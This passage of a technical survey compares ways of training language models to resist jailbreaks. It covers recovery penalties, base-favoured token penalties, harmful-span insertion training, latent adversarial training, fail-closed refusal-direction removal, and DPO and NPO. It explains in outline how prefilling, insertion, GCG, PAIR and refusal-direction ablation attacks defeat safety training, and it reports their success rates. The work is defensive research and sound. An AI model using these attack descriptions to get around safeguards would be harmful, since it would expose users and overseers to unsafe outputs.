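where $q$ is the prefix's probability under $Q$. If a prefix is 100 times as common in $Q$ as in the model's own answers, a weight of 4.6 becomes 460, and recovery is practically certain. For harmful openings that the model avoids, the guarantee is thus too cautious. But it can fail for a prefix that is more common in the model's answers than in $Q$, and the theorem includes no condition to exclude this.

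Under the same weighting, KL divergence counts for little in contexts that the model almost never reaches. This weakens Young's warning that recovery at every depth requires a large total KL divergence and may reduce the model's fluency or knowledge. Spillover through shared weights is probably the greater risk to ordinary abilities.

### A weak signal where recovery is rare

The exact solution describes the end of training, which a model may never reach. When the log-odds of recovery rise slightly, the penalty falls at a rate of $p(1-p)$. This rate is about 0.01 at $p=1\%$ and about a millionth at one in a million. The penalty therefore gives little signal when recovery is unlikely, which is when the model most needs to learn. Young derives a matching bound on the gradient and shows that the gradient is generally above zero, but it can still be too small to be useful.

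A penalty of $-\log p$ instead of $1-p$ solves this problem. The rate becomes $1-p$, which is close to its maximum when recovery is rare. The log-odds in the best solution also rise by $\beta/p$ instead of $\beta$. For a base probability of one in a million and a weight of $\beta = 4.6$, Young's penalty would raise the chance of recovery to only 0.01%, while the logarithmic penalty would raise it to about 35%.

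Decoupled refusal training already uses the logarithmic form, with "sorry" as the only target and no discount. Its strong results are good evidence for a penalty at every position, but they don't test Young's version.

### Whether "Sorry" makes an answer safe

Young's penalty depends on one token at a time and does not reward what follows. Its exact solution also keeps the recovery tokens in the same proportions as in the base model. If the base model gives "I" 0.9% and "Sorry" 0.1% after a harmful prefix, a penalty of 4.6 raises them to about 45% and 5%. Most of the gain goes to "I", which can begin "I recommend" as well as "I cannot".

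Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the formula in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They identified 50 "safety tokens" that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when refusing, favoured more than its base model did. They then added 5.0 to these tokens' logits at every step while the base model answered harmful requests. Young's solution prescribes a constant addition of this kind. Attack success fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. It was 35.0% when they boosted 50 random tokens instead, and 41.5% when they blocked the safety tokens.

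However, the experiment used no harmful prefixes, so the boost could produce a refusal from the first token. The ten strongest safety tokens also included "or", "provide" and a comma. Boosting such common tokens at every step might garble the text, and a safety classifier could count garbled answers as safe.

Other results show that a refusal doesn't always make an answer safe. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. Experimenters can therefore fix a sentence anywhere in the answer before the model writes the rest. The team placed "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at different points in 128-token answers from two base models and had a classifier judge the whole answer:

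| Base model | No fixed refusal | Refusal at the start | Refusal three quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.3% unsafe | 7.7% | 41.9% |
| Dream-7B | 66.5% unsafe | 10.9% | 60.4% |

Diffusion models may behave differently from ordinary ones, and some of the late refusals may have failed because the harmful text came before them. But a recovery token at position 96 has the same problem, since it cannot remove what the user has already read.

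In ordinary models, words about safety can also accompany harmful content. Bach and colleagues prefilled Qwen-3-8B's answers to 384 harmful requests. The model reasoned explicitly about safety in 145 responses, and 136 of those were still harmful. One category in the grading rubric of *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes replies that refuse and then answer.

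A better recovery token would have a fixed meaning. Zhang, Chi and colleagues used a reset token that discards the text before it, and found that the model's text afterwards was almost always safe. But a base model gives a newly added token almost no probability, so Young's formula would need an impractically large penalty. Developers would first have to train the model to use the token, then use the trained model as the KL reference.

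### Penalising tokens that the base model prefers

Bach and colleagues' method needs no list of recovery tokens. They compare a base model with its safety-trained version at each position of a harmful answer and select the 100 tokens whose logits in the base model exceed those in the safety-trained model by the most. These are the base-favoured tokens, $M_t$. The completion loss penalises their squared logits in the model being trained:

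$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{completion}} = \lambda_{\text{reg}}\sum_{v\in M_t} z_v^2.$$

A second loss trains the model to match the output probabilities of a "hybrid teacher", whose logits are

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}} = z_{\text{aligned}} + 0.2\,(z_{\text{aligned}}-z_{\text{base}}).$$

The teacher amplifies the changes that safety training made to the logits. If "I" has a logit of 5 in the aligned model and 2 in the base model, the teacher gives it 5.6. A line break with logits of 4 and 6 in those models gets 3.6.

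The training data consists of the 330 HEx-PHI requests, paired with harmful answers, and 5,000 school mathematics problems. Harmful examples make up 40% of each batch. Each pass takes about five minutes on one H100 graphics processor.

Because the penalty squares logits, it pulls them towards zero, so a base-favoured token with a logit of −3 becomes more probable, not less. Adding the same number to every logit changes the penalty but not the probabilities. Bach and colleagues also increase the penalty's weight with the share of the vocabulary that is base-favoured. But their detection algorithm returns only 100 tokens, and Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000, so by that count the adjustment is below 0.2%.

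The name "base-favoured" can also mislead, because safety training has already made these tokens less probable. Bach and colleagues read them as a sign of incomplete learning, but Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measure a difference with the same sign on unsafe tokens and treat it as successful suppression. Bach and colleagues also find more base-favoured tokens after their own training and present the increase as proof that the penalty works. The count can't show both that the original training failed and that the new training succeeded.

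### Results of the completion loss

The method greatly reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks on AdvBench, which was not part of the training data. Human evaluators scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Model | Original | After completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
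| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, but none of them measures over-refusal. The prefixes were AdvBench's short opening lines, so the results don't show how the models would respond to prefixes with hundreds of harmful tokens.

The new method's advantage over recovery examples is smaller. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, prefilling attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time with recovery examples and 0.5% with the new method, a difference of one answer in 384 test requests. GCG succeeded 1.6% of the time with recovery examples and 0.4% with the new method, but the results varied between runs by more than this gap. Both methods gave the same safety score, 4.4%, after further fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

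On Qwen-3-8B, the number of responses with explicit reasoning about safety rose from 145 to 231, and 196 of the 231 were safe. Bach and colleagues describe this as a shift from belated to proactive reasoning. Qwen-3-8B can reason before it answers, and the prefix may have disrupted this. Training may have restored it, since the teacher exaggerates any difference between the aligned and base models, including the tendency to reason first. But 125 of the 321 safe responses contained no explicit reasoning about safety, so such reasoning can't explain the whole improvement.

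Bach and colleagues also tested whether the method can repair a model after harmless fine-tuning has damaged its safety. Prefilling succeeded 44.5% of the time against the repaired model, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% for three rival methods and 78.4% for fine-tuning without protection. The chart does not name the model, but the repair experiments used Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, not the Qwen-3-8B model that the 16.4% figure refers to.

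The competing methods protect a model during fine-tuning or adjust the resulting weight changes. The completion method instead runs extra training afterwards, and its first stage trains the damaged model to match the original aligned one on mathematics problems. The original model's rate was 47.4%, so most of the repair could come from undoing the fine-tuning, and the completion loss may have added very little.

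### Why penalising punctuation might help

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the conference version of the paper, lists the most frequent base-favoured tokens for Llama-3-8B. The end-of-turn marker comes first, followed by an opening bracket, line breaks, a quotation mark and an ellipsis. None of these is harmful, so it is unclear why suppressing them should make a model safer.

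One possible reason is that harmful instructions often come as lists. After "here are the steps:", a model might give a line break a 90% probability and "I" 1%. If training removed the line break, the other probabilities would grow tenfold and "I" would reach 10%. That has the same effect on "I" as a recovery penalty of about 2.4. But penalising tokens raises "I" substantially only if those tokens hold much of the probability. Bach and colleagues choose them by the gap between two logits, so some may be tokens that neither model would write at that point.

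Formatting and compliance can also vary separately. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) put example answers in the prompt and varied the share that complied with harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B copied the examples' neutral format 86% to 92% of the time, regardless of that share, while its compliance with harmful requests ranged from 10.5 percentage points below its usual rate to 17 points above it. Copying a format from the prompt differs from suppressing formatting tokens within an answer, but the result makes it unlikely that formatting controls compliance in general.

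The punctuation may simply reflect how Bach and colleagues compare the models. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that alignment training mostly changes stylistic tokens, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers. Any list of the largest differences between a base model and a chat model will therefore contain many stylistic tokens, whether or not they matter for safety.

In that case, the teacher could account for most of the effect. Bach and colleagues had already stopped nearly all short prefilling attacks without training, by exaggerating the difference between the two models during generation. However, they describe the mathematics problems as the data for matching the teacher, which would leave the penalty as the only loss on harmful text, but their total loss applies both the penalty and the teacher-matching term to harmful contexts.

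The paper does not test the two terms separately. Training one model with only the penalty and another with only the teacher would separate their effects. A third model, with the penalty on 100 random tokens of similar probability, would show whether targeting the tokens the base model favours matters, or whether almost any disruption is enough to stop a harmful answer.

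## Training against the worst harmful state

Recovery examples and Young's penalty both draw their harmful prefixes from a fixed source, so a model may spend much of its training on prefixes it already handles well. Adversarial training looks for the model's current weak points instead. Each update has two steps. The first searches a set of candidate states for the one from which the model most readily continues harmfully, and the second trains it to refuse from there:

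$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid s^*)\big],\qquad s^*=\arg\max_{s\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\Phi_\theta(s).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of candidate states for request $x$, and the score $\Phi_\theta$ measures how strongly the model favours harm in state $s$. A state can be a request with a partly written answer, or a request whose activations the developer has disturbed. The search restarts at every update because the model's weak points change as it learns.

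### Harmful text inside a refusal

Lyu and colleagues take their candidates from their insertion attack, which exploits autoregressive consistency by placing a short harmful span inside a refusal. They cut a refusal at 32 random positions and attach the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer to each cut. The model then learns to write the whole refusal again after the harmful span. With the earlier invented texts and a span of three words, one training example is

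> [harmful request] I cannot help Sure, here is I cannot help with that.

The loss covers only the final sentence. To choose among the 32 candidates, they compare two continuations from each state $s$:

$$\Phi_\theta(s)=\frac{1}{m}\log\pi_\theta(h_{51:50+m}\mid s)\;-\;\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\frac{1}{|c|}\log\pi_\theta(c\mid s).$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the next $m$ tokens of the harmful answer. The second is the same average for whichever of four refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry", is most likely under the model. Suppose that at one position the harmful tokens have a typical probability of 0.6 and the tokens of the most likely refusal opening have 0.05. Subtracting the second term from the first gives a score of $-0.51+3.00=2.49$. At another position, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 0.92, so training would use the first position.

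All 32 candidates for a request contain the same harmful text, so the search covers only the text's position. Each update still requires scoring up to 160 continuations per harmful example, because each candidate has one harmful continuation and four refusal openings.

Lyu and colleagues included this method in their comparison of plain refusals and recovery examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harmless data made up half of each batch. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three training runs.

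| Attack | Plain refusals | Recovery examples | Worst insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 harmful tokens inside a refusal | 76.6% | 18.4% | 2.7% |
| 100 harmful tokens inside a refusal | 85.8% | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| 25 harmful tokens at the start | 75.3% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 100 harmful tokens at the start | 84.3% | 20.9% | 21.2% |

The new method also worked better than recovery examples against insertions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma, 25-token insertions succeeded 13.2% of the time after training on recovery examples and 0.3% after training with the new method. But 25-token prefills succeeded more often after the new method, 13.8% of the time compared with 7.1%.

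The experiment doesn't show that searching for the worst position helps, because it had no control model trained on one randomly chosen insertion per example. The improvement could come entirely from putting harmful text inside refusals.

### Whether depth is the wrong target

Lyu and colleagues conclude that deeper alignment helps but is incomplete, because a model can recover from a harmful opening and still fail when harmful content appears later. One could object that on Llama-2 each method simply did best against the attack it was trained on.

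Both kinds of training carried over to the other attack, so the sceptic's explanation is too simple. Recovery examples cut the success of 25-token insertions from 76.6% to 18.4%, although no training example had a refusal before the harmful text. The insertion method cut prefill success from 75.3% to 6.5%, although at least one token of a refusal preceded every harmful span in its data. Insertion training transferred better, nearly matching recovery examples on prefills, while recovery examples did much worse than insertion training on insertions.

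Insertion training may work partly through a shortcut. In training, the harmful span follows the opening of a refusal, and the target is that same refusal, so the model can learn to copy it. The results fit this explanation. After insertion training, a 100-token harmful span succeeded 5.9% of the time when a refusal came before it and 21.2% when none did. After training on plain refusals, an earlier refusal made almost no difference. One could test this by inserting the harmful span into an ordinary, helpful answer, which contains no refusal to copy. In normal use, harmful text is also more likely to appear partway through a helpful answer than partway through a refusal.

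Depth still matters in these results, since both attacks succeeded more often against every method as the harmful text got longer. But Qi and colleagues' definition of deep alignment doesn't cover harmful text inserted later, so developers need to vary both the length of the harmful text and what comes before it. The recovery examples in this comparison varied neither, although Qi and colleagues' original examples varied the length.

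A fairer test of generalisation keeps some kinds of harmful context out of training. *INSEP* (2026), a defence against attacks that delete a model's refusal direction, partly does this. It draws one of 86 affirmative openings for each harmful request at every training step, and tests the model on a separate set of openings. The training openings range from formal to terse and include numbered steps, headings and code blocks. One test format turns the request into a title, so the model continues a document.

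Lyu and colleagues also tried attacks that change the request instead of the answer. On 200 HarmBench requests, their training cut the success rate of GCG from 34.5% to 2.5% and that of PAIR from 7.5% to 1.0%. These drops are encouraging, but they compared the trained model only with the original, so training on recovery examples might have produced similar results.

For prefills and insertions, they looked only for refusal phrases, so a model that resumed its refusal and then returned to the harmful answer would pass. They also reported no scores for ordinary ability or over-refusal, so how much the method reduces the model's usefulness is unknown.

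### Searching the activations

Searching over text is slow because tokens are discrete, so an attacker has to try one substitution after another. Activations are continuous, so gradient descent can find a harmful disturbance directly. Latent adversarial training is based on this idea. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to target specific harmful answers.

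They add a vector $\delta$ to the activations of the request's tokens at four layers of the network. In the first step, they adjust $\delta$ to make the harmful answer $h$ more likely and the refusal $r$ less likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;-\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(r\mid x,\delta)\big).$$

The limit $\epsilon$ on the length of $\delta$ stops the search from wrecking the activations altogether. In the second step, they hold $\delta$ fixed and train the model on the same loss with the two answers swapped:

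$$\min_\theta\;-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(h\mid x,\delta)\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

As written, the term that pushes the model away from $h$ would have almost no effect, because the probability of a whole answer is tiny and $\log(1-\text{tiny})$ is about zero. The unlearning experiments instead apply the term to each token separately, which gives a usable signal at every position.

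Like a harmful prefix, the disturbance puts the model in a state where it is likely to comply. But it acts on the request, and the target refusal still begins at the first token of the answer, so the training contains no examples of switching to a refusal after harmful text.

It nevertheless helped against prefills. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Sheshadri and colleagues compared the original model, a model trained with both terms of the loss but no disturbance, and one trained with disturbances to the input embeddings and the later layers:

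| Attack | Original | No disturbance | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

Training without an adversary produced most of the improvement against prefills. The most likely reason is that the training objective includes a term that makes harmful tokens less probable throughout the answer, including after a harmful opening. The disturbances mattered more against PAIR, where training without them had made the model more vulnerable. The absolute success rates depend on the grader. Prefill attacks on the original model succeeded 72.9% of the time according to HarmBench's classifier, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that even the stricter grader used in the table labelled many harmless answers as successful attacks.

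The search's target also matters. In an untargeted version, the first step made the refusal less likely but did not steer towards a harmful answer, and the resulting model was much weaker against prefilling and GCG attacks.

The method needed about nine times as many passes through the network as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2, an earlier defence that ran GCG during training, needed over 6,500 times as many. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the results depend on the choice of data, layers and $\epsilon$, and they tested no model above 10 billion parameters. They could still jailbreak the trained Llama-3 by presenting a harmful request as curiosity about a school history lesson.

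The researchers' own tests found little loss of usefulness. The Llama-3 model scored 61.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, down from 63.8%, and still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. But GPT-4 had written those requests to match the style of the harmful ones, and later studies with harder borderline questions found far more over-refusal.

### Searching without a target

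Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that targeted training is too narrow. Aiming every disturbance at one stored harmful answer trains the model to refuse only one style of compliance, but real attacks also produce role-play, code and answers in other languages.

Their first step learns 64 directions at once, $v_1,\dots,v_K$, without any target answer. Adding a direction $v_k$ to the activations at layer 10 changes the activations at layer 20. They average this change over eight harmful requests to get a vector $c_k$, collect the vectors as the columns of a matrix $C$, and maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

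$$\max_{\|v_k\|=1}\|C\|_*,\qquad \|C\|_*\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|c_k\|.$$

The nuclear norm reaches its upper limit only when the changes are all at right angles to each other. Two changes of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are perpendicular, but only about 1.41 if they are identical. Maximising the norm therefore favours changes that are large and point in different directions. Averaging over requests also favours directions that act in the same way on each request, since inconsistent changes cancel.

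The second step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to behave normally on harmless ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,r,k}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,v_k)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x',y',k}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x',y'_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x',y'_{<t},v_k)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x'$ is a harmless request, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $y'$ is that model's answer to $x'$. The second term also includes the disturbance, so the model has to ignore it when a request is harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues instead removed the disturbance for harmless data.

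The first step does not refer to harm, and a large change in the activations could just as well produce nonsense, so Chen and colleagues checked the outputs. Random starting directions produced harmful answers 17% of the time. This rate rose to 72% after two optimisation steps and then stayed between 62% and 72%. Different directions led to code, role-play, other languages or plain compliance, though no one had specified these styles.

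The next table compares the result with targeted latent adversarial training. The two attack columns give average harmfulness scores out of 100. CodeChameleon disguises a request as a coding task. OR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The last column gives average accuracy on three tests of reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness.

| Model | Training | GCG | CodeChameleon | OR-Bench refusals | Accuracy |
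|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| | Targeted | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| | Target-free | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 29.8 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| | Targeted | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| | Target-free | 2.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 63.1% |

The gain on CodeChameleon is the best support for the argument about narrowness, since targeted training had barely affected that attack. Over-refusal increases less than with targeted training but is still about double the original rate. This may be an underestimate, because the training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench.

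Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to the variety of the directions. In an ablation with 512 directions, training on the 64 most dissimilar ones worked as well as training on all of them, and both worked better than training on a single targeted direction. This shows that 64 are enough, but to separate the effect of variety from the effect of number, they would also need to train a model on 64 similar directions.

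They did not test prefilling or insertions. The refusals in the harmful loss all begin at the first token, so the model gets no practice recovering from harmful text, and the training's effect on prefills is hard to predict. They also acknowledge that adding a fixed vector covers only simple changes to the activations, while real jailbreaks may change them in more complicated ways.

### Removing one refusal direction after another

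A developer can also take away what the model uses to refuse, instead of adding a harmful disturbance. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) build on the finding that deleting a single direction from the activations can switch off refusal in many models. All six jailbreaks they examined also weakened that direction. They call models with this weakness fail-open, like a lock that opens when its power fails, and want refusal to survive the loss of any one part.

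Their training runs for ten rounds, each with three steps:

1. Find the direction whose removal best disables refusal in the current model.
2. Remove it, along with the directions from all earlier rounds, at every layer and token.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests anyway.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions found so far, the removal replaces each activation vector $a$ by $a-QQ^\top a$. With one direction along the first coordinate, for example, this sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the others alone. The loss is

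$$\mathbb{E}_{x,r}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x;\,Q\text{ removed})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x',y'}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x',y'_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x',y'_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The model can reduce the first term only by finding another way to refuse. This worked on Llama-3-8B, where removing all ten directions from the finished model raised attack success from 0% to only 1%. When Coalson and Hong removed only the newest direction in each round, removing all ten afterwards raised attack success to 97%, because the model had kept relying on the earlier ones.

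They compared the method with others on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. DeepRefusal, the closest alternative, removes one refusal direction at random layers and positions and also trains on prefilled answers. The table averages results over the five models. The first column covers six attacks that change the request, the second gives the share of harmless XSTest questions the models answered, and accuracy covers six tests of reasoning and reading.

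| Method | Attack success | XSTest answered | Accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 28.4% | 92.4% | 63.4% | 6.6 |
| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 4.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 62.8% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 79.6% | 62.9% | 6.3 |

Fail-closed training's half-point advantage over latent adversarial training in attack success is not statistically significant. Its advantage in usefulness is larger, and it needs about two passes through the network per update, compared with eleven for latent adversarial training. The XSTest result is weaker evidence because Coalson and Hong trained their models on 200 XSTest questions and tested them on 50 similar ones. The average also hides a drop for Llama-2-7B, which answered 72% of the questions before training and 46% afterwards.

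Recovery examples seem to hurt performance much more in Coalson and Hong's tests than in Qi and colleagues' own, where Llama-2 lost little. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 45.5%. This looks more like poor tuning than an unavoidable effect of learning to recover, because Coalson and Hong used the published settings wherever no official model existed, and those settings may not suit other models.

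Prefilling exposed a large weakness in the fail-closed models. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative answer, the attack's average success rate on these models was 21.7%, down from 49.6%. The rate was at most 5.5% on both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B, but between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B, which accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points.

Yet Llama-3-8B had been the most robust of the five models against attacks on the request, which succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average. It had learned to refuse even with all ten refusal directions removed, but only from the first token of its answer, because the training data contained no harmful prefixes. Extra ways of starting a refusal helped little once the answer had begun with compliance. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefilled answers. DeepRefusal already combines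 such training with the removal of a refusal direction, but Coalson and Hong did not include it in their prefilling test.

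## Lowering the probability of harmful text

Recovery examples and fail-closed training both raise the probability of a refusal. A loss can also directly lower the probability of the words in a harmful answer. These approaches have different effects, though they are easy to confuse because probabilities add up to one, so making one answer more likely always makes others less likely. Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 1%, one particular harmful answer 69%, and all other harmful answers together 30%. If training removes only that one answer and the rest keep their proportions, the refusal rises to just 3% and the other harmful answers to 97%. Raising the refusal to 99% would leave at most 1% for harmful answers at the start, but it would not determine what the model writes after a harmful prefix.

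DPO uses a single formula that aims to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. Zhao and colleagues argue that this formula is poorly suited to learning refusals, and they split it into two losses, one for each goal.

### Why DPO's learning signal fades

For a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$, DPO looks only at the gap

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)},$$

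and its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. Differentiating with respect to $m$ gives

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = -\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta m}}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the weight $w$ that multiplies the whole pair in the DPO gradient. It starts at 0.5, when the model and the reference are identical. With $\beta=0.5$, it falls to 0.27 when the gap $m$ is 2, 0.08 when it is 5, and about 0.007 when it is 10.

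This fading is sensible for ranking answers, since a pair that the model already ranks correctly needs little more training. It is a problem for safety because the gap can grow without the refusal becoming any more likely. If the harmful answer becomes 22,000 times less likely and the refusal's probability stays at 10%, the gap is 10. SFT would still produce a large gradient on that refusal. DPO multiplies the same gradient by $\beta w$, about 0.003, which makes it 300 times smaller. Common optimisers rescale gradients, so the fading would matter less if it affected all the training data equally, but these pairs usually compete with a retain loss that does not fade.

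A gap of 10 is also a small change per token when the harmful answer is long. In a 300-token answer, a total drop of 10 in log-probability averages only 0.033 per token, which makes each harmful token about 3% less likely. An attacker who prefilled the first few tokens would get almost the same continuation as before training, yet DPO would have nearly stopped training on the pair.

Zhao and colleagues also expect DPO to generalise worse to answers outside its training pairs. In their analysis, each complete response has a single score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax's normalising term is the same for the refusal $r$ and the stored harmful answer $h$, so it cancels in the gap between their log-probabilities. DPO therefore raises the score of $r$, lowers the score of $h$, and leaves every other score unchanged.

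In the example with 1%, 69% and 30%, a gap of 10 raises the refusal's score by 5 and lowers the stored answer's by 5. The refusal ends up at 83% and the stored answer at 0.3%, but the other harmful answers still have 17%, and by then the weight is down to 0.007. SFT on the refusal would keep raising its probability as long as any other response had some left. A real model does not keep a separate score for each response, since all responses share the same parameters, so the example only illustrates a tendency. Still, it shows how DPO can nearly eliminate the harmful answer in its data and then do little to reduce the others.

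### When both probabilities move together

Because only the gap counts, DPO can succeed on its own terms while one of the two probabilities moves the wrong way. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Let $g_r$ and $g_h$ be the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x)$. After one small training step, the changes are approximately

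$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_r\|^2 - g_r\cdot g_h\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x) \approx C\big(g_r\cdot g_h - \|g_h\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is positive and contains the step size and the fading weight. If the gradients are unrelated, their product is zero, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less. If they overlap strongly, the two answers move together. With $\|g_r\|^2=4$, $\|g_h\|^2=1$ and $g_r\cdot g_h=1.5$, the refusal gains $2.5C$ and the harmful answer gains $0.5C$. The gap has widened, as DPO wants, and the harmful answer has become more probable. Swapping the two lengths makes both less probable.

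When Yuan and colleagues trained models on a summarisation dataset, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both tended to rise for Mistral 7B and to fall for Llama-3 8B. The rejected answer often had the gradient with the larger norm, which leads both log-probabilities to fall.

Safety training can lower the probability of refusals so much that a model refuses less often than it did before. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO solely to make two chat models refuse more often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

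The preference pairs were the main cause. The models had written both answers themselves, and for over 70% of the requests both were refusals, so DPO was training them to prefer one refusal to another very similar one. In a smaller experiment on single words, training models to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". The update moves the model along the difference between the two words' internal vectors. Subtracting the vectors largely cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

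To find the pairs that cause the problem, Razin and colleagues measured how similar the model's activations were for the two answers in each pair. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity prevented the collapse and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answer also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. DPO on a set of human-labelled answers from a variety of models did not cause the problem. A pair made of a clear refusal and a clearly harmful answer should therefore be fairly safe from this failure, and the fading weight is probably the more relevant objection to DPO on such data.

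### Gradient ascent

The most direct way to suppress a harmful answer is to take the SFT loss on it and reverse the sign. Researchers call this gradient ascent, because training climbs the usual loss instead of descending it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,h)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x)\big].$$

The method comes from machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private details or copyrighted books, without retraining the model from scratch.

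Gradient ascent has no stopping point. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the loss can always go lower. Gradient ascent also pushes harder as a harmful token becomes less likely, when the push is less needed. If a token has probability $p$, gradient ascent pushes its logit down with strength $1-p$, the same strength with which SFT would push it up. A harmful token at 90% gets a push of 0.1, and one already at 0.1% gets a push of 0.999.

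Using gradient ascent to lower the probability of harmful text makes large changes to weights that the model also uses for ordinary text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that models trained this way briefly forgot the target data, then lost their general ability and wrote gibberish. The researchers call this catastrophic collapse. A developer could stop training early to avoid it, but the right time to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

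### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the damage by reusing the fade that hampers DPO. Zhang and colleagues took the DPO loss, deleted the preferred answer, and kept the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h)}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

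This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent times a weight for each answer,

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(h\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)^\beta}.$$

At the start of training the weight $W$ is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With $\beta=0.5$, $W$ falls to 0.013 once the answer's log probability has dropped by 10. A smaller $\beta$ makes $W$ fall more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

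Suppose each full-strength step lowers the log-probability by 1. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 1,000, whereas NPO with $\beta=0.5$ has lowered it by about 14. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple classifier's parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO never stops lowering the probability, but it slows down enough for a retain loss to offset its effects on other text.

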